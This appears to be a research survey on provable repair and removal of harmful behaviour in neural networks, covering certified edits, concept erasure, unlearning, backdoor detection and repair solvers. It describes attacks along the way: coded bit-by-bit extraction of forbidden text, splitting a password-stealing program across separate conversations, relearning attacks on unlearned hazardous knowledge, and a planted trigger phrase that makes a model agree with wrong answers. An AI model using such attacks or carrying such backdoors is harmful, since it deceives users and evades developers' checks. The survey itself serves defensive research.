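A classifier that scores the complete reply can catch harm that no single token reveals. *FORGE* already uses a toxicity classifier this way to determine whether to keep an edit. Passing the classifier is also a well-defined condition, since a program that always gives the same text the same score will always pass or always fail a given reply.

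BEAVER, a method developed by Wadhwa and colleagues, can prove such statements for one prompt at a time when replies are sampled. It builds a tree of possible replies. At each step it takes the most likely unfinished reply and runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. When a reply is complete, the classifier passes or fails it. If the replies that have passed so far account for 70% of the probability, those that have failed for 5%, and the unfinished ones for 25%, then the true chance of a passing reply is between 70% and 95%. More computation can only narrow that range.

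With this method, it is much easier to prove that a prompt is dangerous than that it is safe. If the developer requires a 99% chance of a passing reply, the 5% of failures is enough to prove the prompt dangerous. To prove it safe, BEAVER would have to find passing replies with a combined probability of 99%, which is hard when replies are long because the probability is divided among so many of them. If the model's most likely token has a 90% chance at every step, the most likely reply of 100 tokens has a probability of only about 0.003%. In tests on five models with 4 to 70 billion weights, Wadhwa and colleagues reported that BEAVER produced up to 7.6 times as many proofs that a prompt was risky as a method based on random samples.

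BEAVER checks a model but doesn't repair it. No current repair method can put a classifier's verdict on a whole reply into a quadratic program, because the verdict isn't a linear function of the weights. A developer could still repair the model by other means and then use BEAVER to check whether the condition holds.

The proof would inherit all of the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier misses 2% of harmful replies, and a repair provably removes every reply it would catch. Any harmful reply the model can still produce is then one the classifier misses. The developer can't tell from the 2% rate how many of these replies remain, because that rate was measured on ordinary text. The repair must also suppress any harmless replies that the classifier wrongly flags.

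A small refusal study in *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) shows how much can depend on the scoring. Andric wrote 24 prompts, 12 benign and 12 harmful, and scored the replies by keywords. A reply to a harmful prompt counted as a correct refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" and no harm marker, such as "ransomware". Under those rules, "I'm sorry, I can't help with ransomware" would fail, while an apology followed by usable instructions would pass if it contained no harm markers.

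Andric used a tool called BlockCert-Edit to make a simple edit to TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion weights. The edit multiplied the output of one component in one of the model's 22 blocks by a constant.

| Multiplier | Benign prompts answered | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no edit) | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 0.50 | 12 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| 0.40 | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| 0.33 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
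| 0.25 | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| 0 | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Andric chose 0.33 as the reference edit, which still left nine of the twelve harmful prompts without a correct refusal. Andric made this choice using the same prompts that produced the score, so the result on new prompts could well be worse. Similar edits to three blocks of Llama-3.2-3B produced no refusals, though Andric treats this as a narrow probe and not as evidence that the model lacks a refusal mechanism.

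The edit's certificate records the before-and-after scores in a form that anyone can recompute, and it bounds how far the edit moved the model's internal vectors on the tested prompts. The shift was about 4.3 at the edited block and at most 42.2 at the final hidden state. This doesn't prove that the model refuses. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, object that such a bound gives the size of the movement, not the resulting behaviour. The unwanted skill could survive a large shift, and a small shift could still cause damage elsewhere. Andric also says that the certificate doesn't extend to prompts outside the tested set.

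### No reply helps a reader do harm

Most people take the policy to mean refusing harmful requests, but nobody knows how to write that as a condition that a program can check. Uddin and colleagues prove results about skills such as modular addition, where a formula gives the right answer for every input. They note that harmful capabilities have no such formula, and that people disagree about whether a given output is harmful. Wadhwa and colleagues also accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees are relative to whatever checker the user supplies.

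Glukhov and colleagues argue that the difficulty is fundamental. Their first argument concerns models that read and write programs. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. No algorithm can therefore decide for every program whether it acts as malware. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they point to the long struggle to detect viruses as a sign that the problem is hard in practice anyway.

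Their other argument does apply to replies of limited length. Suppose a policy allows some replies and forbids others. A user could agree on a code with the model in which some allowed replies stand for forbidden ones. A harmful message is still harmful in code if the reader can decode it, so those allowed replies ought to be forbidden too. Someone who sees only the reply can't tell which code is in use, so the only consistent policies are to allow everything or to forbid everything.

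In the worst case, a model that can give only two replies can still reveal a forbidden text. The user asks for the text one bit at a time, and the model answers "yes" for 1 and "no" for 0. A text of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 8,000 questions.

This argument assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes, and Glukhov and colleagues expected the models of 2023 to make mistakes. More importantly for guaranteed repair, the argument shows only that a condition on the text of the reply can't fully capture harm. It doesn't rule out repair, which changes how the model responds to a prompt and could in principle make the model decline to use the code at all. A specification that also takes the prompt into account avoids the problem, but then somebody has to define which prompts count as requests for harm.

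An attacker can also avoid asking for anything harmful. In an example from Glukhov and colleagues, a user asks in three separate conversations for a company email that asks the recipient to download an attachment, a function that saves keystrokes to a file, and a function that emails a file to a server. Each request has honest uses, but together the replies make a program that steals passwords. The attack would work even if every reply satisfied a condition on single replies. Repairing the weights can't prevent this, because the model has no record of the other conversations when it replies in one.

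Such attacks require the user to know how the pieces fit together, and for many kinds of harm that knowledge is the hard part. Still, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) concludes that developers should measure how much a model's replies help an adversary work out dangerous information, rather than judge each reply separately. It also warns that proper defences will make the model less useful to honest users. For instance, refusing to write the keystroke function would stop the attack but also turn away people building keyboard shortcuts.

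### Narrow rules that can be specified

A developer could still prove something narrower. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for all programs, but many specific rules are easy to check. For example, a developer might require that the model never reproduces a certain password, or that an agent never issues a command to delete files outside its own folder.

Glukhov and colleagues see some promise in syntactic rules for protecting the tools and data that a model can reach. The objection about codes is much weaker there, because a tool normally runs only commands written in its own format. A person can decode a disguised message, but a disguised delete command has no effect unless something decodes it before it reaches the tool.

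Keeping a model on one topic is another rule that allows a partial proof. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give the example of a health chatbot that shouldn't help with tax fraud. They train a small second model, the guide, only on text about the permitted topic. The system releases the main model's answer only if the main model's probability for it isn't too many times higher than the guide's. The guide never reads the user's prompt, so an attacker can't influence its probabilities. This puts an upper limit on the probability that the system produces any particular off-topic answer, whatever the prompt.

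This method adds a procedure around the model rather than repairing it, but it shows what a narrow specification can and can't guarantee. Emde and colleagues can't list every off-topic answer, so they compute the limits for a finite sample. Each limit also applies to only one exact wording. If a million wordings of the same forbidden answer each have a limit of one in a billion, their combined probability could still be as high as one in a thousand.

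To fix a missed refusal that a user has reported, the developer may not need a definition of harm. Under greedy decoding, the model gives exactly one reply to each listed prompt. A person can write a suitable refusal, and the specification can require the model to produce that text word for word and then stop. The person judges harm before the solver starts, and the remaining condition is a list of margins that anyone can check.

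## Can a harmful behaviour be removed with certainty?

Correcting listed replies leaves the underlying ability in the model, so a developer may prefer to remove the ability itself. Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a network do, try this by switching off the neurons that seem to produce a behaviour, deleting particular weights, or pushing the network's internal values in a different direction. They usually then run the edited model on test prompts and treat the edit as successful if the behaviour no longer appears. Uddin and colleagues replace those tests with a proof, though so far only for small networks and skills with an exact definition.

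### What a certified edit claims

Their smallest network takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and has one output for each of two skills. Skill A should be on, meaning that its output is positive, when the first number is above 0.5. Skill B depends on the second number in the same way. A certified edit that removes A and keeps B comes with two kinds of claim:

- **Removal:** output A is zero or below for every input in a region where skill A used to be on.
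- **Preservation:** output B is still positive throughout a region where B should be on, and still zero or below throughout a region where it should be off.

A region here is a box, such as every input whose second number lies between 0.6 and 1.

The edit can take three forms. Ablation switches a neuron off by setting its incoming weights to zero. A weight edit cuts the connection between one neuron and one output. Steering adds a fixed amount to each neuron's input, and the size of that amount is called the dose. All three change the network's stored numbers, so the same prover can handle them.

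The prover converts the weights to exact fractions and splits each ReLU into two cases, depending on whether its input is positive. It then passes the problem to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for an input in the region that violates the claim. If it proves no such input exists, the claim holds for the whole region. If it finds one, it returns that input, which shows the developer exactly where the skill remains.

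For a box, the certified radius measures how far the edges can move outwards with the proof still holding. In one toy network, Uddin and colleagues ablated skill A and proved that skill B stayed on wherever the second input number was at least 0.6. The certified radius was 0.0961, so the proof also covers values down to 0.5039. It couldn't have covered much lower values, because skill B is supposed to turn off at 0.5.

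A network can also pass a removal proof while still reacting to the input that used to trigger the skill. Uddin and colleagues measured how much output A could change when only that input changed. In a network with cleanly separated skills, the edit reduced this from 22 to less than 0.001. In a deliberately entangled network, the removal claim was also true, but the measure fell only from 63 to 10, and much of the mechanism behind the skill still worked.

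### Why testing can't prove removal

Uddin and colleagues prove that no finite deterministic black-box test can certify that a harmful behaviour has been removed. In a black-box test, the tester sees only the model's outputs. The test is deterministic if the same answers always lead to the same next question and the same verdict.

The proof constructs a network that passes the tests and still has the skill. Suppose a tester wants to confirm that skill A is gone for inputs between 0.6 and 1, and tries 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Now suppose the network contains three extra ReLU neurons that the edit missed. They receive the input minus 0.71, minus 0.75 and minus 0.79, and output A is

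50 × (first neuron − 2 × second neuron + third neuron) − 1.

| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Output A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (tested) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.75 (not tested) | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.80 (tested) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −1 |
| 0.90 (tested) | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.11 | −1 |

The first neuron starts an upward slope at 0.71, the second turns it downwards at 0.75, and the third flattens it at 0.79, so their sum is zero outside this range. The sum is zero at every tested input, so output A is −1 there, but the skill is on between 0.73 and 0.77. None of these neurons feeds output B, so even a full proof that skill B is preserved would succeed.

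A test at 0.75 would catch this tent, but another would fit between 0.75 and 0.80. Any finite set of tests leaves gaps, and a tent can be narrow enough to fit in one. Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help. If a deterministic tester approves a network that has truly lost the skill, adding a tent between the tested inputs creates a second network that gives the same answers on those inputs. The tester would therefore run the same tests and approve the second network too.

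The narrower a spike in output A is, the steeper its sides must be to reach a given height. If the tester knew a limit on how fast A could change, they could prove the behaviour had been removed by testing a fine enough grid of inputs and finding A far enough below zero at every point. But the tester can't learn that limit from outputs at finitely many points. Someone would have to work it out from the weights, and the test would then no longer be black-box.

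The theorem concerns continuous inputs, whereas there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so a developer could in principle test them all. But GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10^23 prompts of just five tokens, so in practice any test still leaves prompts unchecked.

The tent in the proof is artificial, so such tents might not occur in practice. Uddin and colleagues first built one that a grid of 40,401 test points and 300 random inputs missed, and the solver found it in a band 0.0006 wide. They then searched for similar cases in networks trained in the ordinary way. They found none among 160 networks with two or three inputs, but three among 160 networks with four or five inputs. Each of the three had passed a full grid, 1,000 random inputs and checks on skill B, yet the solver returned an input where skill A was still on. Two million further random inputs didn't hit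 the surviving regions, which puts their size below 1.5 millionths of the domain at 95% confidence.

Three in 160 is about 2%, but these networks are tiny, so we can't infer a rate for language models from that figure. The result does show that a skill can survive in a hidden pocket without anyone deliberately putting it there.

The theorem doesn't cover testers who choose inputs at random. They can't prove that no pocket exists, but they can put an upper bound on its likely size. If a pocket fills a thousandth of the region, 1,000 random tests miss it 37% of the time and 5,000 miss it less than 1% of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops statistical guarantees for claims about a network's internal mechanisms that stay valid when the researcher decides during sampling how many samples to take and where.

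*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows that risk estimates from random testing can be badly wrong when a failure depends on a rare condition and the expected number of tests that meet it is about one or less. An average over random inputs is also a poor measure of safety if someone is deliberately searching for inputs that trigger the failure.

The theorem also does not cover white-box analysis, which uses the model's weights. Uddin and colleagues present one example, the SMT solver, as the way around their own result.

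### Switching neurons off or steering them

For networks with one hidden layer, Uddin and colleagues work out exactly how steering differs from ablation. If steering pushes down only the neurons that ablation would switch off, the steered output equals the ablated output plus a remainder. Each neuron adds to this remainder the amount by which its activity exceeds the steering dose, multiplied by its outgoing weight. If a neuron's activity never goes above 3, a dose of 2 can leave up to 1 of that activity, and a dose of 3 has the same effect as ablation.

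A higher dose isn't always safer. In one example, three neurons have constant activities of 1, 2 and 3 and outgoing weights of 4, −4 and 2, and the output is their weighted sum minus 1.

| Dose | Neuron activities | Output A | Skill A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | +1 | on |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | −1 | off |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | +1 | on |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | −1 | off |

The skill comes back at dose 2 because the steering turns off the neuron that was suppressing the output. A developer who found that dose 1 worked and doubled it to be safe would undo the removal.

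Steering is usually less precise than this in practice. A common method subtracts the network's average internal state when a skill is off from its average when the skill is on, then pushes the internal state in the direction of the difference. This tends to also move neurons that skill B relies on. For any given input, output B then shifts in proportion to the size of the push until some neuron switches on or off.

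In the toy network with separated skills, the certified radius for skill B was 0.0996 before any edit, and ablation did not change it. Under this kind of steering, the radius fell to 0.0908 at dose 4 and to 0.0656, about a third below its original value, at dose 16. At higher doses the preservation claim failed. The theorem covers the shift in the output at each input, but the fall in the radius is a measured result.

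Ablation has no side effects only if the neurons it switches off don't contribute to skill B. That was harder to arrange in bigger networks. In one with two hidden layers, ablation reduced skill B's certified radius from 0.0938 to 0.0742. In a small transformer, a simplified version of the architecture behind today's language models, the radius fell by more than 60%, from 0.034 to 0.013. Steering did worse in the transformer, since no dose both removed skill A and preserved skill B.

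### How large a model the proofs can handle

The computation needed for exact solving grows quickly, because each ReLU can double the number of cases. Sixteen ReLUs give up to 65,536 cases, and 40 give up to about a trillion. Text makes this worse, because every choice of token is another case. When Uddin and colleagues encoded the token choices directly, the solver ran out of time at every size they tried.

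They got further by letting the input be any blend of token vectors. These blends include every real sequence and many impossible ones, so a proof about them applies to all real text, but the solver may fail to find a proof even when the claim is true of real text. The table shows how long the solver took to prove one claim about an unedited transformer, with a limit of 300 seconds. Width is the number of values the model holds for each token. Attention heads are the parts that carry information between positions in the text.

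| Width | Attention heads | Tokens | Exact token vectors | Vectors shifted by up to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 32 s | 155 s |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 40 s | 230 s |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 12 | 1 | 6 | 31 s | timed out |
| 16 | 1 | 6 | 120 s | timed out |
| 16 | 2 | 8 | timed out | timed out |

Within these limits, a harmful behaviour can be removed with certainty. On a transformer of width 8 with two heads and six tokens, Uddin and colleagues ablated one attention head and three neurons and proved that skill A was off for every possible token sequence. Both parts of the edit were necessary, because the skill survived when they switched off only the attention heads or only the neurons outside them.

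Standard language models also use a rescaling step called LayerNorm, and softmax inside their attention heads. These involve exponentials and divisions, which the exact method can't encode. Uddin and colleagues therefore switched to bound propagation, which carries an upper and a lower limit for each value through the network. The limits are always correct but can be looser than necessary. The two methods gave identical radii on the toy network, where both work.

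The largest case is a standard transformer with two layers and a width of 64. The proof covers shifts in 448 numbers at once, about nine times as many as the exact method could handle. The edit blocks attention at chosen positions, because a search found no separate set of components responsible for skill A. The certified removal radius is 0.0091, and an attack on the internal values first brought the skill back at 0.03, so the true radius lies between these values.

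These distances are much smaller than the distance between tokens. Swapping one token for its nearest alternative moves the model's input by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius. A region that small around a prompt contains no other prompt, so somebody who can only type text learns no more from the proof than from running the original prompt. Uddin and colleagues accept this and claim robustness to continuous shifts, not to changes of wording.

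All their results also assume a skill with an exact definition, such as detecting whether a text contains more opening than closing quotation marks, but harmful abilities have no exact definition.

### Erasing a concept from the hidden states

Concept erasure is another kind of removal, and it works on much larger models. It changes a model's hidden states so that they no longer reveal some property of the text, such as the gender of the person described. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that provably hides the property from linear classifiers, which multiply each number in the hidden state by a weight and add up the results.

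LEACE relies on the theorem that a linear reader can get no useful information about a property exactly when the average hidden state is the same for texts with and without it. Suppose two texts with the property have hidden states (2, 2) and (2, −2), and two without it have (0, 1) and (0, −1). The averages are (2, 0) and (0, 0), so they differ only in the first number. LEACE sets that number to its overall average of 1 in all four hidden states, which is the smallest change that makes the averages equal. The hidden states are now (1, 2) and (1, −2) for the texts with the property, and (1, 1) and (1, −1) for those without it.

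Real hidden states have correlated entries, so the general formula first rescales the hidden states to vary equally in every direction. It then removes the directions linked to the property and reverses the rescaling.

A standard linear classifier trained on the four edited points would give them all the same score. But a classifier that squares the second number separates them perfectly, because it gets 4 for the texts with the property and 1 for the others. Even the crude rule "has the property if the second number is above 1.5" gets three of the four right. The theorem doesn't exclude such a rule, because it covers the error measures people normally use to train classifiers, not the number of right answers.

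This gap matters because a language model's later layers are nonlinear and may be able to use information that a linear classifier can't find. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tested for such information in 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights. They used LEACE to erase gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from a middle layer, then trained a small nonlinear network to predict each property from the edited hidden states. On average, the network beat always guessing the more common answer by 18 to 19 percentage points, and it did better than such guessing in 34 of the 39 combinations of model and property.

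Avitan and colleagues' own method also removes nonlinear traces. It reduced the same kind of reader's accuracy to chance in 35 of 39 combinations when they allowed accuracy on a related task to fall by up to 10 points. That is a large improvement, but they describe it as a measurement with one type of reader, not a guarantee.

The LEACE theorem also applies only to the data used to fit the formula. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that averages which match on that data may not match on new data. They also found that a property can stay readable within subgroups after LEACE has hidden it overall. In chest X-rays, for example, they could still detect a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

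Blocking every possible reader is harder. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) does this in a toy case by moving one group's points exactly onto the other's. In the example above, that would mean moving (1, 2) to (1, 1) and (1, −2) to (1, −1). For general data, *LEACE* conjectures that nobody can do this without damaging the hidden states unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could store the property in encrypted form, which would make even finding it intractable.

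Removing a harmful behaviour may also unavoidably impair related abilities. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves that when a concept in an image generator is entangled with related concepts, no method can erase it perfectly without affecting them.

Even perfect erasure wouldn't necessarily make a model safer. A model needs to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, so erasing its distinction between harmful and harmless text could disable its refusals and leave its knowledge of how to do harm intact.

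### Unlearning

In unlearning, the developer chooses training material, such as texts on dangerous biology, and changes the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines the usual standard of success as similarity to a model retrained from scratch without that material.

Certified unlearning methods give a statistical guarantee that the resulting model is practically indistinguishable from one retrained without the removed data. Uddin and colleagues note that this guarantee concerns the training process and not what the model does afterwards. A model that was never trained on a dangerous protocol might still work it out from the ordinary chemistry in its remaining training data.

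Most unlearning methods for language models have no proof that they remove the targeted knowledge, so researchers rely on tests. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) made those tests harder. They applied five methods to Llama-3-8B, then tested it on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gets about 25%. They tried several attacks, including optimised prompts and examples placed before the question, and recorded the highest accuracy any attack achieved. They also wrote 100 safe but closely related questions to check what else the model had lost.

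| Method | Hazardous questions, asked directly | Hazardous questions, best attack | Safe related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69% | not attacked | 100% |
| RMU | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| ELM | 33% | 49% | 48% |
| NPO | 29% | 54% | 36% |
| simNPO | 26% | 60% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27% | 62% | 38% |

When asked hazardous questions directly, the models treated with RMU and simNPO scored about equally badly. Under attack, the simNPO model recovered most of its original accuracy and the RMU model hardly any. But RMU also reduced the model's score on safe questions to roughly chance, so it seems to have removed expert biology knowledge in general, not just the dangerous part. RMU did less damage to another model, Zephyr-7B, which still scored 47% on the safe questions, but the best attack on that model got 36% of the hazardous ones right.

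The results on the safe questions are somewhat uncertain because Diamant and colleagues generated the questions with a language model, and a human expert checked only a separate set on cybersecurity. Still, all five methods removed at least half of the safe knowledge, which is too much for a few bad questions to explain.

Other work from 2025 and 2026 finds the same weakness. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, reports an experiment in which optimised additions to the prompt recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), training an unlearned model on a few examples of the forgotten material, or of related material, brought all of it back, while unrelated examples did not. This suggests the knowledge had remained in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the problem to methods that mostly change the dominant directions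 in the hidden states, which further training easily restores. It proposes changing the minor directions instead.

Some evidence suggests that removal can last. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed facts on five topics and then retrained the model on two of them. On the other three topics, the model got only 3 of 60 questions right after 200 steps of retraining and 9 of 60 after 1,000. But separate facts may be easier to remove than a broad skill such as biology, where each part helps the model reconstruct the rest.

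A successful attack doesn't always prove that unlearning failed. The strongest attacks feed the model optimised vectors that correspond to no real text, and *SoK* warns that these can produce answers the model never learned. *Position* (2026) therefore recommends running the same recovery test on a model retrained without the material. If the attack recovers the knowledge equally well from both models, the attack is supplying it. However, retraining a large model is expensive, and unlearning is meant to avoid that expense.

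### Backdoors that nobody knows about

So far the developer has known what to remove. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a model shows only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, however, the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the model learns to agree with the user. After training, it agrees with nearly every wrong suggestion that follows the phrase. Without the phrase, it gets about 88% of questions right, the same as before.

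A backdoor is in effect the tent from the theorem, placed at an input nobody will test. To find this one by testing, somebody would have to guess the phrase. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), each trigger is a sequence of three random words. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 1.25 × 10^14 such sequences, and a tester who tried 1,000 per second would need about 4,000 years to try them all.

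A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't put it in a repair set, but may still be able to ban the behaviour. One of the backdoors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* makes the model write "MY NAME IS BOB". The output-layer repair from the previous section, which stops greedy decoding from ever picking a chosen token, would block that sentence whatever the trigger was, but the model would lose that token in all its other answers too. This repair wouldn't help with the capital cities, because "Quito" is a good answer to some questions and is only a fault when given to the wrong one. A developer who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour can't specify what to repair.

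Examining a model's internals may reveal backdoors that testing can't. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* argues that the trigger can be read from the weights. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that looks for unusual internal behaviour when a backdoor fires. It separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly on three kinds of planted backdoor. Such a detector could flag a triggered prompt even if nobody knows the trigger, but it doesn't remove the backdoor.

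Searches of a model's internals can also fail. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with eight billion parameters that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. The trigger's signal travels through directions that the model doesn't normally use to represent which language a text is in, so a search of the middle layers for signs of French would miss it.

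*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* examines whether removing a known backdoor also weakens others. The researchers planted eight backdoors in a model, removed them one at a time and measured the effect on the rest. If removing one does weaken others, a developer could plant a backdoor and then train it away in the hope of also removing an unknown one. That would be an empirical patch, and the developer could not check whether it had removed a backdoor nobody had found.

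A proof over all inputs would rule out a hidden trigger without anyone having to find it. Uddin and colleagues showed that skill A was off for every token sequence their small transformer could read, so no secret phrase could turn it back on. The same assurance for a language model would require a proof that covers every prompt.

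## How many of the possible prompts can a proof cover?

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 10^91 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10^20 prompts would remain, and the same computer would need more than 3,000 years to check them.

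A list can still cover a narrow family of prompts. A template with six gaps and ten possible words for each gives a million prompts, and a developer could run them all. A much broader family needs a proof about a region, which covers inputs nobody has run.

The repair that bans a single token already has a proof for every prompt, because the ban holds whatever hidden state the prompt produces. A model that should refuse some requests and answer others has to treat prompts differently, so a proof of that behavior has to account for how the network processes the input.

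### Turning a region into a list of corners

Sotoudeh and Thakur prove statements about infinitely many inputs by reducing those inputs to a finite list. Their small example network takes one number, x. Its ReLUs switch on or off at 0 and 1, so its graph is made of straight pieces that meet there. The output falls from 0 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at −1 until x reaches 2.

Suppose the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. A straight piece always has its highest and lowest values at its ends, so it is enough to check those endpoints, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call "key points". The smallest repair lowers one weight from 1 to 0.8.

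| Key point | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| 1.5 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

All three outputs are now within the limits, so every output in between is too.

This argument works only if the pieces stay fixed while the weights change, but in an ordinary network they move. Doubling one of the weights in the example moves a switching point from 1 to 0.5, so the solver would be checking the wrong corners. Sotoudeh and Thakur solve this with a "decoupled" network, which has two copies of the weights. They freeze one copy and use it only to determine which ReLUs are on for a given input. The other copy computes the output with those settings, and the repair changes only this copy. The corners then stay fixed, and the output at each corner is exactly linear in the weights of the repaired layer.

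For a list of points, the algorithm calculates how much each output would change per unit change in each weight, writes the specification as linear inequalities, and passes them to a solver. The solver either returns the smallest change that satisfies them or proves that no change to that layer of the decoupled network is enough. For a region, the algorithm first finds every straight piece inside it, then runs the same steps on the corners of those pieces. Listed points can be repaired with almost any activation function, but regions need one made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, because a curve can peak between the corners.

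The repaired model is no longer an ordinary network. Tao and colleagues point out that a simple implementation doubles its size, but a more careful one stores only one extra layer.

### Why this fails in thousands of dimensions

The number of corners grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. For the 100 lines from clear to foggy digits, Sotoudeh and Thakur needed 16,024 key points, or about 160 per line. The aircraft network is much smaller, but each of its two-dimensional slices needed about 15,000 key points.

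Theory predicts that a network with m neurons has on the order of m^n pieces in an n-dimensional region. A network with 100 neurons would have about 100 pieces along a line, 10,000 on a two-dimensional slice and 10 billion in five dimensions. This is why Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired the aircraft network on slices of its five-dimensional input space and not on the whole space.

GPT-2 represents each token as 768 numbers, so a prompt of 20 tokens has 15,360 dimensions. A box in n dimensions has 2^n corners, even without any pieces inside it. In 16 dimensions that is 65,536 corners, and in 15,360 dimensions it is a number with more than 4,600 digits.

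### What later methods reached

In 2023, Tao and colleagues found a way to repair regions without decoupling the network or listing the linear pieces inside each one. They add constraints that force each ReLU to be either on at all of a region's corners or off at all of them. This makes the network linear across the whole region, so the solver needs only the region's corners.

The number of input dimensions matters less if the region has few corners. For example, Tao and colleagues rotated a foggy picture of an 8 to seven angles and required the network to answer "8" for every blend of the seven pictures. Each picture has 784 pixels, but the region has only seven corners, and repairing five such regions took 59 seconds. A developer could do the same with the token vectors of seven prompts. However, a blend of these vectors, unlike a blend of pictures, almost never corresponds to a real input,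 so the proof would cover little real text beyond the original seven prompts.

Tao and colleagues also repaired an aircraft network over its entire valid input space. They divided the space into 27,600 pieces, and after 102 seconds the network provably satisfied all five of its safety properties on every valid input. But the network is tiny, with only five inputs. On much larger image classifiers, with 60.2 million and 143.7 million weights, they repaired only listed images, 50 at a time, and no regions of the input space.

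In 2024, Nawas and colleagues repaired longer lists, of up to 10,000 images at once, on vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models. The largest, ViT-L/32, has about 300 million weights. They changed only the last layer, and only the parts of it that score the labels in the repair set. The earlier layers stay fixed, so their size hardly affects the solver. Solving for 10,000 images took about 52 minutes.

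Proofs about regions are also easy at the last layer if the region consists of hidden states. In the earlier two-number repair, the repaired rows for the safe and harmful tokens differ by (−0.38, 0.24), a vector of length 0.45. Dividing the margin of 0.1 by this length gives about 0.22, so the safe token scores higher than the harmful one for every hidden state within that distance of (1, 2). The calculation would be just as short for a model with billions of weights. Finding out which prompts produce those hidden states is harder, because the developer has to run the prompts one by one or prove something about all the earlier layers.

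ProRepair, from Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, changes the early layers and leaves the later ones alone. For one faulty input, it works as follows:

1. Find a small box of internal values, close to the current ones, in which the later layers provably give the right answer.
2. Train the early layers until the input lands in that box.

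ProRepair searches a region of inputs for the one that violates the specification most badly, repairs the network on that input, and runs a verifier to try to prove the whole region correct. If the proof fails, it cuts the region in half along the dimension that seems to matter most and repeats the process. It returns a repaired network only when the verifier has proved every piece correct.

Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair on 36 aircraft networks that violated a safety property. It fixed all 36, in at most 21 seconds each, while the method from Tao and colleagues fixed eight. This comparison may understate how well the older method works. One of its 28 failures was on a network that Tao and colleagues had made safe over the whole input space. They had divided that space into 27,600 pieces, whereas Ma and colleagues describe a division into just over 500, and the required properties also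 differed.

ProRepair also handled about 18 times as many dimensions as the older method. On a small classifier of colour photographs, the older method worked for regions with up to nine varying pixels. ProRepair succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts with 160 varying pixels, each allowed to shift by up to two brightness levels out of 255. Each pixel can take five values, so one region contains up to 5^160 images, or about 10^112, which is more than the number of 20-token prompts.

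A proof can cover an enormous number of inputs if they lie close together. Images that close together look almost identical, and a network computes similar values for all of them. But prompts that ask for the same thing can be far apart, and prompts that differ by one word can need opposite answers.

A large number of dimensions can also be misleading. In another test, Ma and colleagues let all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit vary and succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, but each pixel could move by only 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.004 apart, so the region contains only one image that such a file could store, even though it contains infinitely many points. The small transformer in the previous section had the same limitation, because its certified radius was far smaller than the distance between tokens.

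### Why the bounds get loose

ProRepair avoids counting corners by using bound propagation. Uddin and colleagues also used this method to put limits on each value in a transformer. The limits become less precise at each uncertain step. For example, suppose the input to a ReLU lies between −1 and 1. The verifier replaces the ReLU's bent graph with a straight line above it and another below it. At an input of 0, the ReLU outputs 0, but the upper line allows 0.5. The next layer starts from this wider range and adds its own imprecision.

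Ma and colleagues show how much this matters by running ProRepair with three verifiers. The table shows how many of 50 repairs succeeded with each verifier on the photograph classifier.

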